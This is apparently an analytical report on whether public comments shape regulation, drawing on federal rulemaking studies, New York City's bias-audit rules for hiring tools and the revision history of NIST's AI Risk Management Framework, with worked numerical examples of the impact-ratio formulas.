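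One way to deal with several of these problems at once is to find requests that could not have affected the draft and check how often it includes the requested changes anyway. Suppose a standards body receives 200 requests during its comment period, and 60 of the requested changes (30%) appear in the next draft. Suppose also that the drafters froze the text on June 1 but published it on July 1, and that another 200 similar requests arrived in between. The drafters could not have acted on these later requests, but 40 of the changes they asked for are in the draft too.

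The late requests show how often a reasonable request is met without the requester's influence. At that rate, 40 of the original 60 changes would have appeared anyway, so commenting can account for at most about 20 of them. Some of those 20 may have resulted more from a private meeting than from a comment. Chance also matters with samples of this size, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 3 to 37 requests.

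The estimate also depends on how similar the two groups are. If the late commenters had heard rumours about the new draft, they would have asked for things already in it, making commenting look less effective than it was. If they had read the old draft carelessly and asked for stranger things, commenting would look more effective than it was. The estimate also applies only to the group as a whole. It doesn't identify which 20 changes came from comments, so individual cases still need a grade.

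Real consultations rarely provide such a comparison, but provisions that attracted little or no comment are a rough substitute. Fan and Yao studied 12,243 proposed obligations from 29 EPA rulemakings. The agency revised 69.0% of the 168 obligations that five or more commenters addressed, and 51.5% of the rest. Since obligations that drew little or no comment were often revised too, a change that follows a comment is weak evidence by itself that the comment caused it.

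Part of the remaining 17.5-percentage-point gap may not come from individual comments, because the rules that attract the most comments may also change more throughout. When Fan and Yao compared provisions within the same rule, heavily commented provisions had 1.54 times the odds of being revised, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 2.87. That range is compatible with no effect or a large one.

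Their data also show that comments could explain only a small share of the revisions. The EPA revised about 6,300 of the proposed obligations, while commenters addressed only 684. Even if the agency had revised all 684, nearly nine in ten of the revised obligations would have drawn no comment. The true share may be lower, since Fan and Yao did not measure how many relevant comments their software missed.

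### What the largest study of binding rules found

Binding rules are the best source for a base rate because US agencies generally publish the proposal, the comments and the final text. Spangher and colleagues collected 42.3 million comments, 17,198 proposed rules and 22,400 final rules from 44 federal agencies, covering 2016 to 2026. Their results on changes come from the 11.7 million comments on Regulations.gov, the main federal site, and only 71% of those had text that the software could use. They had not yet run their main analysis on the 30.6 million comments filed with the FCC, or on comments from a few other agencies with separate filing systems.

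Language models split the rules into provisions and the comments into 13.6 million claims. Other software proposed likely matches between provisions and claims, and a language model accepted or rejected each one. The researchers tested the system on the FCC's net neutrality decision, where an earlier researcher had used the agency's own citations to recover about 1,200 links between comments and responses. The system found 88% of those links. It was much less reliable for some other agencies, including the Food and Drug Administration, where the researchers had few confirmed matches to train it on.

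In the 6,954 dockets where researchers could compare a proposal with a final rule, 57% of the proposed provisions survived, roughly 49% unchanged and 8% modified, and 43% disappeared. This split is approximate. In an internal audit of the pairings, a second review by a language model led the researchers to relabel about a fifth of them. The final rules also contained almost six times as many new provisions as modified ones, so looking only at edits to existing text would miss most of what agencies wrote after the comment period.

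Spangher and colleagues sampled 1,000 pairs to find out whether commenters had supplied any of the wording. Each pair matched a commenter's claim with a provision in the final rule that the agency had modified (800 pairs) or added (200 pairs). A language model classified 10.8% of the pairs with modified provisions and 26% of those with added ones as cases where the agency took wording directly from the comment. It classified a further 11.8% and 32%, respectively, as cases where the agency addressed the commenter's concern in its own words. Across all 1,000 pairs, 35.0% shared only a topic, and in 35.4% the agency rejected the commenter's suggestion even though it changed the text.

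Counting only sampling error, the 95% confidence intervals are about 9% to 13% for the 10.8% rate and about 20% to 32% for the 26% rate. Errors in the model's labels add more uncertainty. A person checked 51 pairs that the model had labelled as direct uptake and agreed with 80% of the labels, which would reduce the two rates to about 9% and 21%. But the same person found borrowed language in most of the 19 other pairs in the check, so the model may also have missed cases. The shared wording was highlighted during the check, which could have helped the person notice real borrowing or led them to see borrowing where there was none.

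One result supports using shared wording as evidence that a comment led to a change. When an agency said it agreed with a comment, its final text used the comment's wording 74% of the time, compared with 2.6% when it said it disagreed. An agency's explanation and the text of its rule are separate pieces of evidence, and here they are mostly consistent.

Spangher and colleagues say that agencies adopt commenters' wording 11% to 26% of the time when they rewrite provisions. This figure is a share of the claims made in comments, and it counts only claims that matched a provision the agency had changed or added. It isn't a success rate for all comments, because it leaves out those on provisions that stayed the same. It can also understate how many rewritten provisions contain a commenter's wording. If ten people each make one claim about a provision and the agency copies a phrase from one of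 them, the rate is 10%, even though a commenter's words did reach the text.

### Why agencies cite comments and change nothing

Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) seems to contradict this account. According to Tran and colleagues, Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly comments from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping control of their policy. This explanation fits the duty to respond that Levin describes, since an agency that has to answer significant comments will cite many that it doesn't follow.

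*When Will They Listen?*, an earlier Mercatus Center study of rules with large economic effects, supports the same explanation. Agencies gave their most detailed replies to comments about a rule's legal basis, but rarely changed policy in response. Overall, they made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. Requests to clarify the language succeeded more than half the time, and substantive requests succeeded significantly less often. Many of those clarifications would not count as technical changes, so 42% is too high an estimate of how often commenters change what a rule requires.

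The results from Love and from Spangher and colleagues can both be true because they are shares of different things. Love started with the comments that agencies cited and checked whether the text had changed. Spangher and colleagues started with text that had changed and checked whether it resembled a comment. In this invented rulemaking, 1,000 commenters make one request each:

| | On provisions that changed | On provisions that stayed the same | Total |
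|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Requests the agency cites | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Requests whose wording it adopts | 42 | 0 | 42 |

The agency makes no change in response to two thirds of the comments it cites (100 of 150), as in Love's study. Among requests about provisions that changed, the agency adopts the wording of 14% (42 of 300), close to the 13.8% that Spangher and colleagues found for modified and added provisions combined. Only 4.2% of all requests supply wording for the final rule. Neither study reports the share of all requests that do so, which is the figure a person deciding whether to write a comment would most like to know.

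The two studies also have similar results. Spangher and colleagues found that agencies agreed fully with 25% of the comments they responded to and partly with another 11%, for a total of 36%. In Love's data, about a third of citations came with a change. Agreeing with a comment is not the same as acting on it, but both results suggest that most comments that agencies answer still fail.

### Do mass campaigns change rules?

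An organised campaign can fill a docket with thousands of copies of one letter. The largest campaign Spangher and colleagues found sent about 98,000 nearly identical comments on a 2017 review of national monuments. They checked 10.8 million comments for duplicates, and a fifth of these belonged to 424 groups of 1,000 or more matching comments. When tracing changes, each group counts as one request. Software can recognise copies with small edits, but it tends to miss campaigns that reword every letter, which is now easy to do with language models.

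The number of comments alone doesn't seem to have much direct effect on the text. Earlier research cited by Tran and colleagues found that mass comments had little measurable influence on final rules. Holm and Goodwin suggest a likely reason, that individuals' mass comments tend to contain little new or specific information. Organised interests instead send very long comments, apparently to prepare for later lawsuits, a practice Holm and Goodwin call "packing the record". In Fan and Yao's data, about a third of the comments that addressed a particular EPA obligation came from groups of form letters. Counting each group once did not weaken the association between comments and revisions, so the number of copies doesn't explain that association.

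Campaigns may still influence agencies indirectly, through members of Congress. For *Policy Influence*, Judge-Lord hand-coded a random sample of rules, recording whether each coalition of commenters got the outcome it sought. Coalitions with more members of Congress on their side won more often, and large campaigns and congressional involvement tended to occur together. The *Conclusion* to the same study argues that campaigns are most likely to influence agencies by attracting members of Congress. But as Judge-Lord acknowledges, a prominent issue could attract both the campaign and the politicians, so the campaign might have added little. If it did have an effect, comparing comments with the final text would probably not detect it, because the letters may contain no request specific enough to match.

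### Why these rates don't transfer to voluntary guidance

NIST is almost absent from the data behind these numbers. Spangher and colleagues could use only 43% of its comments, the lowest share of any agency in their study, and found six proposed rules from it. Only 215 of the 494,487 links they established between comments and provisions in final rules involve NIST. If their sample of 1,000 pairs was proportional to those links, it probably contained one NIST pair or none. Medicare, the EPA and the Federal Aviation Administration together account for almost half of the links, so the uptake rates may mostly describe how those agencies handle comments on subjects like hospital payments, pollution and aircraft repairs.

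NIST also faces different legal incentives from the EPA. It can leave comments on voluntary guidance unanswered, so there might be few citations for Love's measure to count. When NIST does credit commenters with a change, its statement may be stronger evidence than a similar one from the EPA, because fear of a lawsuit is unlikely to be the reason for it, although NIST could still want to appear responsive.

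It isn't clear whether to expect higher or lower rates for voluntary guidance than for binding rules. Courts can strike down a binding rule that departs too far from the proposal, but drafters of voluntary guidance can rewrite a whole chapter in response to one comment and ignore the next. Drafters who want companies to adopt their guidance have a practical reason to listen to those companies, but not to commenters whose cooperation they don't need.

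## Can comments change the formula of a required test? The New York City bias audit

New York City changed the formula of a legally required test between the first and second drafts of its rules, and the agency in charge credited the change to comments. The test comes from Local Law 144 of 2021, which bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

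The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rule in three versions. It published the first draft in September 2022, in *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), and a second notice with a revised draft on December 23. It published the final text in April 2023, in *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The department postponed enforcement to April 15, 2023 because it had received so many comments, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green in *New Proposed Rules for NYC's Automated Employment Decision Tools Law* (2022). The final rule took effect on July 5.

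The department's page for the first draft, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022), has 20 online comments from 17 commenters. Twelve of them also commented on the second draft, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, a much higher share than returned for NIST's risk framework, though neither of the department's pages includes everyone who wrote by email. At least five of the 17 sell audits of algorithms, so a broad rule would bring them business. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, told the department that commercial voices had dominated the discussion and that those of job candidates were "conspicuously missing".

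### From average scores to the median

For tools that accept or reject candidates, all three versions kept the usual impact ratio, which compares groups' selection rates. Many tools instead give each candidate a score, and for these the first draft divided a group's average score by that of the highest-scoring group.

The second draft replaced the average with a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The impact ratio became a group's scoring rate divided by the highest group's scoring rate. The choice of formula can reverse a result, as in this invented example with four candidates in each group:

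| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 100, 20, 20, 20 | 45, 45, 40, 30 | |
| Average score (first draft) | 40 | 40 | 40 ÷ 40 = 1.0 |
| Share above the overall median of 35 (second draft) | 25% | 75% | 25 ÷ 75 = 0.33 |

One very high score pulls up group A's average and hides the low scores of its other three members. An employer who interviewed the top half of this pool would see three people from group B and one from group A. The second formula measures this difference.

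Another weakness of using averages is that their ratio depends on where the scale starts. If two groups average 40 and 50, the ratio is 0.80. A vendor who added 50 points to everyone's score would raise it to 90 ÷ 100, or 0.90, without changing anyone's rank or the share of each group scoring above the median.

But the median formula checks only one cutoff. Suppose group C scores 90, 90, 10 and 10, and group D scores 55, 55, 45 and 45. Both groups average 50, the overall median is 50, and half of each group is above it, so the ratio is 1.0 under either formula. An employer who interviews only people with scores above 80 would interview two people from group C and nobody from group D. A 2023 paper, *Local Law 144: A Critical Analysis of Regression Metrics*, argues more generally that both formulas miss differences in how groups' scores are distributed.

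The rule requires employers to publish the ratios but doesn't set a passing level. Readers may apply the "four-fifths rule", a federal rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. Fred Oswald of Rice University pointed out that this standard is uneven. Selection rates of 1.5% and 2% fail it with a gap of half a percentage point, while rates of 76% and 95% pass with a gap of 19 points. Oswald recommended also considering other statistics, but the final rule requires only the ratio and the rates used to calculate it.

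### Who asked for a different formula?

The department's second notice lists the new calculation among the changes that resulted from "various issues raised in the comments". This is a documented link, the strongest of the four grades of evidence, but it connects the change only to the comments as a whole. In the notice, the department doesn't name a commenter or explain what was wrong with the average.

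The clearest known objection came from Holistic AI, which sells audits. Its October comment warned that an average is uninformative if there are outliers or if the scores have two peaks. The summary posted on the city's site suggested looking at the distribution of scores but didn't propose a replacement formula. Dropping the average matches this objection, but the origin of the median rule is unclear. The department may have chosen it itself, or taken it from another letter or from testimony at the hearing.

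Holistic AI wrote again in January 2023 to warn that the new formula could also give misleading results when the distribution of scores has two peaks. This time the department did not change the formula.

### Small groups and missing data

The first draft's examples grouped candidates by sex and race together, for instance as Hispanic women or Asian men, but its text didn't specify whether auditors had to do the same. Holistic AI and Shea Brown, chief executive of the audit firm BABL AI, both asked for clarification. Brown (2022) explained in *Public Comments on the Proposed Rules for Local Law 144 of 2021* that many vendors test their tools for fairness only between broad groups. The second draft required results for the combined groups, as well as separate results for sex and for race.

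Finer groups are also smaller, which several commenters had warned about. In *Written Comments from Merve Hickok Regarding Proposed Rules on NYC Local Law*, Hickok (2022) asked for guidance on jobs with too few applicants to make the ratio meaningful. Parity, another audit firm, reported that some of its audits had produced misleading results for small groups. The final rule lets an auditor exclude a group from the ratio calculation if the group makes up less than 2% of the data. The auditor must justify the exclusion, and the published summary must still include the group's size and its selection or scoring rate.

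A percentage cutoff is an odd solution to this problem, because the reliability of a rate depends mostly on how many people are in the group. The department's own example has 168 applicants, including four men in the Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander category. They make up 2.4% of the data, so the auditor can't exclude them. Three of the four scored above the median, for a scoring rate of 75%. If one fewer had, the rate would have been 50%. But in an audit of 100,000 people, the auditor could leave out a group of 1,900.

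Readers can at least see how small such groups are, probably thanks in part to Brown. The second draft's example for scoring tools gave rates without the number of applicants. In a second letter, Brown (2023) asked the department to add those numbers because readers can use them to judge how uncertain a ratio is. The final example includes them, and the rule now requires them in every published summary. Of the changes in this case, this one most closely matches a single commenter's specific request, though others may have asked for the same thing.

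Missing demographic data was a harder problem. Many vendors don't know their candidates' sex or race, and one asked how it could carry out the audit. Jiahao Chen, who runs an audit consultancy, warned that people who decline to disclose this are not a random sample. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce raised the problem again in *Proposed Rules, NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023). The final rule requires the auditor to report how many people the calculations leave out because their category is unknown.

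That number lets a reader estimate how bad the true result could be, which wasn't possible under the earlier drafts. In the department's example, the tool selected 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women, for an impact ratio of 0.98, and the calculation omits another 250 people. If all 250 were women whom the tool had rejected, the ratio would be 0.81. But the vendors had asked how to audit without the data, and the rule still includes no method for doing so.

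### Which tools need an audit?

Local Law 144 covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The first draft limited this phrase to cases where the employer relied on the tool's output alone, gave it more weight than any other criterion, or used it to "overrule or modify" a conclusion reached in another way. The second draft deleted "or modify". A recruiter who lowers a candidate's rating from 70 to 60 after seeing the tool's score has modified a conclusion but arguably hasn't overruled one.

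The department again credited comments and said it wanted a more focused definition. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), had asked the department to replace the passage containing these words. The law firm Seyfarth Shaw had called the definition ambiguous in its *Comments Regarding Proposed Rules to the Use of Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022).

Critics thought even the first draft was too narrow. The New York Civil Liberties Union described an employer that uses two tools and gives them equal weight, so neither needs an audit. A single tool is also exempt if it counts for 30% of a decision while an interview and work experience count for 35% each, even though the tool may often decide who gets the job.

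After the second draft, Brown wrote that employers very rarely use tools in any of the three ways, because most products show recruiters a score alongside other information. Data & Society (2023), a research institute, likewise expected the definition to exclude most tools on the market. Sanford Heisler Sharp, a law firm that represents workers, predicted that employers would describe every tool as one part of a "holistic inquiry". In its letter, the firm asked the department to restore "or modify" and drop the condition about weight (*Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, 2023).

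The Chamber, by contrast, asked the department in a January letter to delete the second and third situations, which would have left only tools that employers rely on exclusively. It argued that the rule would reduce the number of candidates businesses could consider during a labour shortage. The department kept its December definition and didn't explain why it had turned down either side. The only reason it gave for the narrower wording was the remark about focus.

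People who knew the market predicted that most tools would escape the rule, though some of them sold audits. The prediction is difficult to test because employers make the first judgement about whether the rule covers their tools. If an employer's website has no audit summary, an outsider can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, uses an exempt one, or is breaking the law. A low number of published audits therefore wouldn't confirm the prediction.

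The department did widen the definition of machine learning and related techniques. The first two drafts covered a technique only if it met three conditions, one of which was that its developers had refined it through cross-validation or with training and testing data. Hickok objected that requiring all three would seriously narrow the law. Brown added that simple algorithms with no training can discriminate too, and asked the department to delete the definition. The final rule drops the training condition and keeps the other two. However, a tool needs an audit only if it also meets the "substantially assist" test. If Brown is right that few tools do, the wider definition makes little difference.

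### Grading the changes

In its notices, the department attributes all eight changes in this table to comments. The evidence linking each change to particular commenters is weaker, and its strength is rated in the last column.

| Change | Version | Closest known request | Link to that request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share above the median replaces average score | December | Holistic AI criticised averages | Matching request for dropping the average; none known for the median |
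| "Or modify" deleted from the definition of covered tools | December | U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted the passage replaced | Matching request |
| Auditors may not have jobs with, or a financial interest in, the employer or vendor | December | Brown wanted stronger independence | Matching request |
| Results for combined groups of sex and race required | December | Brown and Holistic AI asked whether they were mandatory | Matching request for clarification |
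| Training condition deleted from the machine-learning definition | April | Hickok and Brown | Matching request |
| Groups under 2% may be left out of the ratio | April | Several commenters raised small samples | Matching request for a small-group rule; none known for 2% |
| Number of people with unknown demographics reported | April | Several commenters raised missing data | No known request for this solution |
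| Number of applicants reported for scoring tools | April | Brown | Matching request |

Business groups lost the dispute over who counts as an independent auditor. The Chamber asked the department to go back to its first definition, which excluded only people involved in using or developing the tool. It argued that the stricter version would raise costs and that no universal standards existed for outside auditors. The department kept the stricter version, which also suits firms like BABL AI because employers can no longer give the work to their own staff.

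The Institute for Workplace Equality, an employers' association, sent the department a letter thanking it for incorporating some of the Institute's comments and those of others. The Institute praised whole sections of the draft but did not identify a change it had requested, so the letter is weak evidence of its own influence.

The department revised how auditors calculate and report the impact ratio, but it did not adopt any of the requests to broaden the audit. The New York Civil Liberties Union wanted audits to consider age and disability, and to check whether the traits that a tool measures matter for the job. Brown proposed a basic risk assessment, since bias can also come from the way an employer sets up a tool or a recruiter interprets its scores. Chen wanted tests of statistical validity and a choice of several measures.

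## What changed in NIST's AI risk framework after comments?

NIST revised its AI Risk Management Framework between the second draft in August 2022 and the final text in January 2023, changing which risks organisations should measure, when they should show that a system is safe and when they should consult outsiders about the tests. Some of the new wording closely follows comments from Amazon Web Services, a trade association and two university research groups. But NIST credited its consultation only in general terms, so no change has a documented link to a particular comment.

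The framework has four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, Map covers the setting in which a system will work and the harms it could cause, Measure covers testing, and Manage covers the decisions that follow. Under each function, NIST lists outcomes called subcategories, such as a record of the test sets and metrics an evaluator used. None of them includes a pass mark, because NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate, and there is no formula like New York's to compare. The changes are therefore mostly about what an evaluator tests, when, and with whose help.

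NIST began consulting in 2021 with a request for information, before there was a draft to edit. In UC Berkeley's *Responses to NIST Artifical Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021), researchers asked NIST to cover "global catastrophic risks". The first draft didn't mention them. In the second draft, a year after the request for information, NIST recommended that development and deployment stop where "catastrophic risks are present", which matches the researchers' request. The same researchers then asked NIST to keep the passage, and the final text has a close version of it. Comparing the drafts can't show whether this second request had any effect.

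When NIST announced the first draft, it promised that feedback received by April 29 would go into the second, before it knew what most of that feedback would be. So its later statement that the second draft "incorporates the constructive feedback received" is weak evidence about any one change. In the final text, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), NIST credits the request for information, three workshops, comments on a concept paper and two drafts, public forums and "many small group meetings". A commenter could have made the same request in one of those small group meetings, with no public record of it.

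### How the Measure function grew

The March 2022 draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) had seven subcategories under Measure. One covered tests of accuracy, reliability, robustness, resilience, explainability, interpretability, privacy, safety and bias. The August draft had 18 subcategories, with separate entries for safety, bias, security, privacy and several other properties. It also added the environmental impact of training and managing models.

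The final text has 22. The four new subcategories cover:

- monitoring a system while it is in use
- examining risks to do with transparency and accountability
- checking whether the tests and metrics themselves work
- giving users and affected communities a way to report problems and appeal outcomes, and using that feedback in the evaluation

NIST lets organisations choose which subcategories to apply, so a longer list may not lead to more testing. Some existing subcategories also became weaker. In the second draft, evaluators were to consult domain experts, users, external stakeholders and affected communities. In the final text, they consult such people "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so a company that accepts more risk can justify consulting fewer.

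The second draft also called for "regular" evaluation of bias, security and privacy. NIST removed that word from all three subcategories and tied each to the risks that the organisation had identified under Map. It kept the word for safety. A reviewer at the consultancy Avanade had commented on the list in the second draft that many of the measurements wouldn't be relevant to every system. For example, a self-driving truck is unlikely to need regular privacy reviews. The change may have little practical effect, because the introduction to Measure still recommends testing all systems before deployment and regularly while they operate.

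Commenters could not see NIST's detailed advice on measurement during this round. NIST released a companion playbook of suggested actions with the second draft, but it covered only the Govern and Map functions. A spokesperson said the agency was still working on the other two, according to FedScoop's *NIST releases expanded artificial intelligence risk management framework draft* (2022). Readers would look to the playbook for specific ways to carry out a test, so comments on Measure could address only its short list of outcomes.

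### What counts as a trustworthy system

Organisations using the framework's Measure function are meant to test for its list of trustworthy characteristics. The first draft listed twelve, in three classes: "technical", "socio-technical" and "guiding principles". Fairness, accountability and transparency were guiding principles, and the Measure function didn't include them among the properties to test. In the second draft, NIST dropped the classes and combined the characteristics into seven, most of them pairs such as "secure and resilient".

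Academic commenters disagreed about this. UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) praised NIST for removing a confusing split. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2022) thought the old classes had made it easier to compare frameworks from different countries. NIST kept the pairs despite CSET's objection that they imply a special relationship between two terms and hide tensions with others.

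NIST also changed some definitions, including that of reliability. The first draft defined a reliable model as one that consistently generates the same results, within acceptable statistical error. The second draft adopted a definition from an ISO specification, under which a reliable system performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time would meet the first definition but not the second. Evaluators using the second definition would therefore have to check the answers as well as rerun the same test.

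In its comments on the first draft, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association for technology companies, had asked NIST to align its terms with ISO's in general, but had not asked for this particular definition. NIST had also invited comments on how well the draft fitted ISO's work, so it was probably already considering the change.

NIST changed its definition of safety twice. A reviewer at Avanade commented that the first draft's passage on safety seemed to cover only physical safety and leave out mental health. In the second draft, NIST wrote that AI systems should not "cause physical or psychological harm" or endanger life, health, property or the environment, and cited the ISO specification. Amazon Web Services pointed out that ISO's definition doesn't mention physical or psychological harm, and NIST removed the phrase.

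Amazon had a good reason, since a quotation should match its source. But NIST could have kept psychological harm in a separate sentence. The word "health" may still cover it, but someone evaluating a companion chatbot, for example, no longer has an explicit reminder to test for it.

### Grading the technical changes

| Change | Version | Closest known request | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability means working without failure, not repeating the same result | August 2022 | ITI wanted ISO's terms | Matching request |
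| Safety includes psychological harm | August 2022 | Avanade | Matching request |
| Psychological harm removed from the definition of safety | January 2023 | Amazon Web Services | Matching request |
| Organisations measure the risks they have listed, starting with the most significant, instead of only the most significant | January 2023 | UC Berkeley | Matching request |
| Organisations show that a system is safe before deployment | January 2023 | UC Berkeley | Shared wording |
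| "Regularly" removed from tests of privacy, bias and security | January 2023 | Avanade questioned regular privacy reviews | Matching request for privacy; none known for the other two |
| New subcategory on monitoring systems in use | January 2023 | ITI wanted continuous monitoring after deployment | Matching request |
| Consultation of outsiders only "as necessary" | January 2023 | None known | No link |
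| Test sets for accuracy should be realistic and represent expected use | January 2023 | None known | No link |
| Remaining safety risk should not exceed the organisation's risk tolerance | January 2023 | None known | No link |
| Users and affected communities can report problems and appeal | January 2023 | None known | No link |

The requests in this table come from only four commenters, but NIST posted 76 comments on the second draft alone, so other letters may well have asked for the changes marked "no link". The removal of psychological harm counts only as a matching request, even though Amazon supplied the exact replacement text, because the words are ISO's and anyone who checked NIST's quotation would have found the same wording.

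### Amazon's edits and Berkeley's

Amazon Web Services sent NIST eleven proposed edits to the second draft, with a reason for each. By a generous count, the final text adopts nine of them in whole or in part, but only the safety definition went in exactly as Amazon proposed.

One edit that NIST partly adopted came from Amazon and was about companies that build on someone else's model. It said that a developer "who makes AI software available, such as pre-trained models" can see risk differently from a company that deploys the model. NIST used almost the same sentence. But Amazon's passage also made the deployer responsible for creating a trustworthy system, while NIST wrote that everyone involved shares that responsibility. Amazon sells AI services to other businesses, so the part NIST changed probably had more commercial value to it.

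NIST also adopted an edit from Amazon that changed the tone. The second draft warned that AI systems can amplify inequitable outcomes. Amazon asked NIST to add that this happens "without proper controls", and that AI can "fix" such outcomes when those controls are in place. NIST made both additions but replaced "fix" with "mitigate and manage".

NIST rejected the proposed edit that would have reduced testing the most. Amazon wanted to add a paragraph saying that the cost of measuring reliability, robustness, resilience, explainability and interpretability may not be justified for low-risk systems. The final text says only that a low-risk finding may suggest "potentially lower prioritization", which slightly softens a sentence already in the second draft. NIST also declined to add a section Amazon had drafted, including a table, that compared the framework with ISO standards.

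The Berkeley researchers' similarly detailed letter contains twelve proposed edits to the framework, one of which concerns a heading in a diagram. NIST adopted nine of the other eleven in whole or in part, the same number as for Amazon.

The most important change concerned which risks to measure. NIST's first draft had organisations choose ways of measuring the "enumerated" (listed) risks. In the second draft, NIST narrowed this to "the most significant risks". Suppose a hospital lists twelve risks from a diagnostic tool and judges three of them most significant. Under the second draft, it could leave the other nine unmeasured if it documented that decision. The Berkeley researchers argued that some lesser risks may be cheap to reduce, so an organisation should at least decide what to do about each one. In the final version, NIST restored "enumerated" and told organisations to start with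 the most significant risks. Because "enumerated" was already in the first draft, it doesn't count as wording shared with the comment.

The researchers also objected to a subcategory stating that the "deployed product is demonstrated to be safe", because a company could read it as permission to test after release. They suggested "the product to be deployed" instead. The final text refers to "the AI system to be deployed", and NIST made the same change to the subcategory on validity and reliability, which the researchers hadn't mentioned.

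NIST turned down the researchers' parallel request that the Manage function have organisations plan a response to every identified risk. The final text covers only risks "deemed high priority". The hospital should therefore work through all twelve risks when it measures, but it needs a planned response only to those it ranks highly. NIST also left out a sentence the researchers had proposed for the introduction to make clear that the framework is about risks to people as well as to AI systems.

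Amazon and Berkeley scored equally but changed different things. Amazon's edits were all to Part 1 of the framework, which explains risk and trustworthiness. They changed how the framework describes AI and who is responsible for its risks, but none was to the Measure function. Berkeley's adopted edits include changes to what organisations measure and when. On this evidence, the Berkeley academics had more effect on evaluation than Amazon.

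Two letters are too few to compare companies with academics in general. In both, the commenters drafted text for NIST to use, and an agency can accept a finished sentence much more easily than a general complaint. Most of the accepted edits were also rewording or explanation, so the acceptance rate of nine in eleven is weak evidence of how often commenters change a test.

CSET proposed in its letter that NIST describe human bias as present throughout decisions about AI, "including the design, implementation, operation, and maintenance of AI". Those words appear in the final text, as does a sentence that CSET wrote about senior management. CSET also complained that NIST had defined accuracy but not validity, and the final text includes an ISO definition of validity.

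### What the trade association and rights groups got

ITI had commented at every stage since 2021, and it repeated requests that NIST hadn't met. One was to distinguish systems that affect people, such as hiring tools, from systems that don't, such as those that analyse weather data for other machines. ITI argued that identical requirements for both would burden companies without any benefit. It had already asked for this distinction in its comments on the concept paper and the first draft. After the third request, NIST wrote that systems that interact only with other machines and were trained on non-sensitive data may call for lower initial priority, but that they can still have consequences for safety.

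ITI's comments on measurement are easier to trace in the final text. ITI asked NIST to acknowledge a lack of industry consensus on "robust and verifiable measurement methods", and the final text includes this wording but omits "industry". ITI also asked NIST to state that being unable to measure a risk doesn't imply that a system poses "high or infinite risk". NIST wrote that it doesn't imply "either a high or low risk".

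NIST adopted ITI's sentence but added two words, so it accepted only part of ITI's position. ITI's version protects a company from having to stop work because a risk is hard to measure. NIST's version also prevents the company from treating an unmeasured risk as a small one.

NIST did not adopt two of ITI's larger requests. ITI had repeatedly asked for a separate "Respond" function for incidents, but NIST kept the four functions and added more about incidents to Manage. ITI had also pressed for criteria to help companies judge how risky a particular use of AI is. NIST still leaves that judgement to companies, so two of them can test the same kind of system and apply different standards to the results.

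Civil liberties groups asked for bigger changes. The ACLU wanted more substantial guidance on whether to build or deploy an AI system at all, including how to consider "non-AI alternatives". NIST's second draft already told organisations to take "viable alternative systems" into account, and NIST changed this to "viable non-AI alternative systems" in the final text. The added term matches the ACLU's wording but falls short of the guidance it asked for.

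The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) wanted protections against AI practices that lack a scientific basis, such as biometric categorisation. Neither the final list of characteristics nor the Measure function mentions biometric categorisation. This omission may reflect the type of document more than the weight NIST gave to EPIC, because a voluntary framework meant for every sector was unlikely to restrict particular uses.

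### The generative AI profile

In 2024, NIST applied the framework to generative AI in a companion document, NIST AI 600-1. On its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) page, NIST says the document proposes actions for managing generative AI risks in line with an organisation's goals and priorities. According to NIST's announcements, the April draft listed 13 risks and more than 400 suggested actions, and the final version in July listed 12 risks and just over 200 actions.

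The number of actions fell by about half, but that doesn't show how much testing NIST removed. If the draft had separate actions for testing whether a model reveals personal data from its training set and whether it reveals email addresses, merging them would lower the count by one without removing a test. Deleting an action to repeat a red-team exercise after each update would also lower the count by one, but it would remove many tests. The count also doesn't show whose request NIST followed. Unless NIST explained the cut, a company that had asked for a shorter document could claim only that the change matched its request, not that its request caused the change.

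Consumer and privacy groups also took part. Public Knowledge, a technology policy group, responded to the April draft (*NIST AI RMF Comments*). On generative AI, EPIC warned NIST that labels and watermarks on AI output have technical limits that make them ineffective without other measures. It also urged NIST to engage more with affected communities, and was not asking for fewer actions in either case.

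### The revision under way

NIST had planned a formal review of the framework, with input from the AI community, by 2028. Before that review took place, the White House used its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) now carries a notice that a revised version is in progress.

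The order most clearly affects Govern, which has a category on diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce. Measure doesn't name any of the three subjects, but its subcategories on fairness and environmental impact are related to two of them, and NIST could change those subcategories as well. The generative AI profile follows the framework's structure, so changes to the framework may require changes to the profile, which could matter to companies in Texas that rely on it for a legal defence.

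Because of the order, dropping the diversity category from the next version would be weak evidence that a commenter had influenced NIST, even if a trade association had asked for the change.

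## What changed in NIST's guidance on testing models for misuse?

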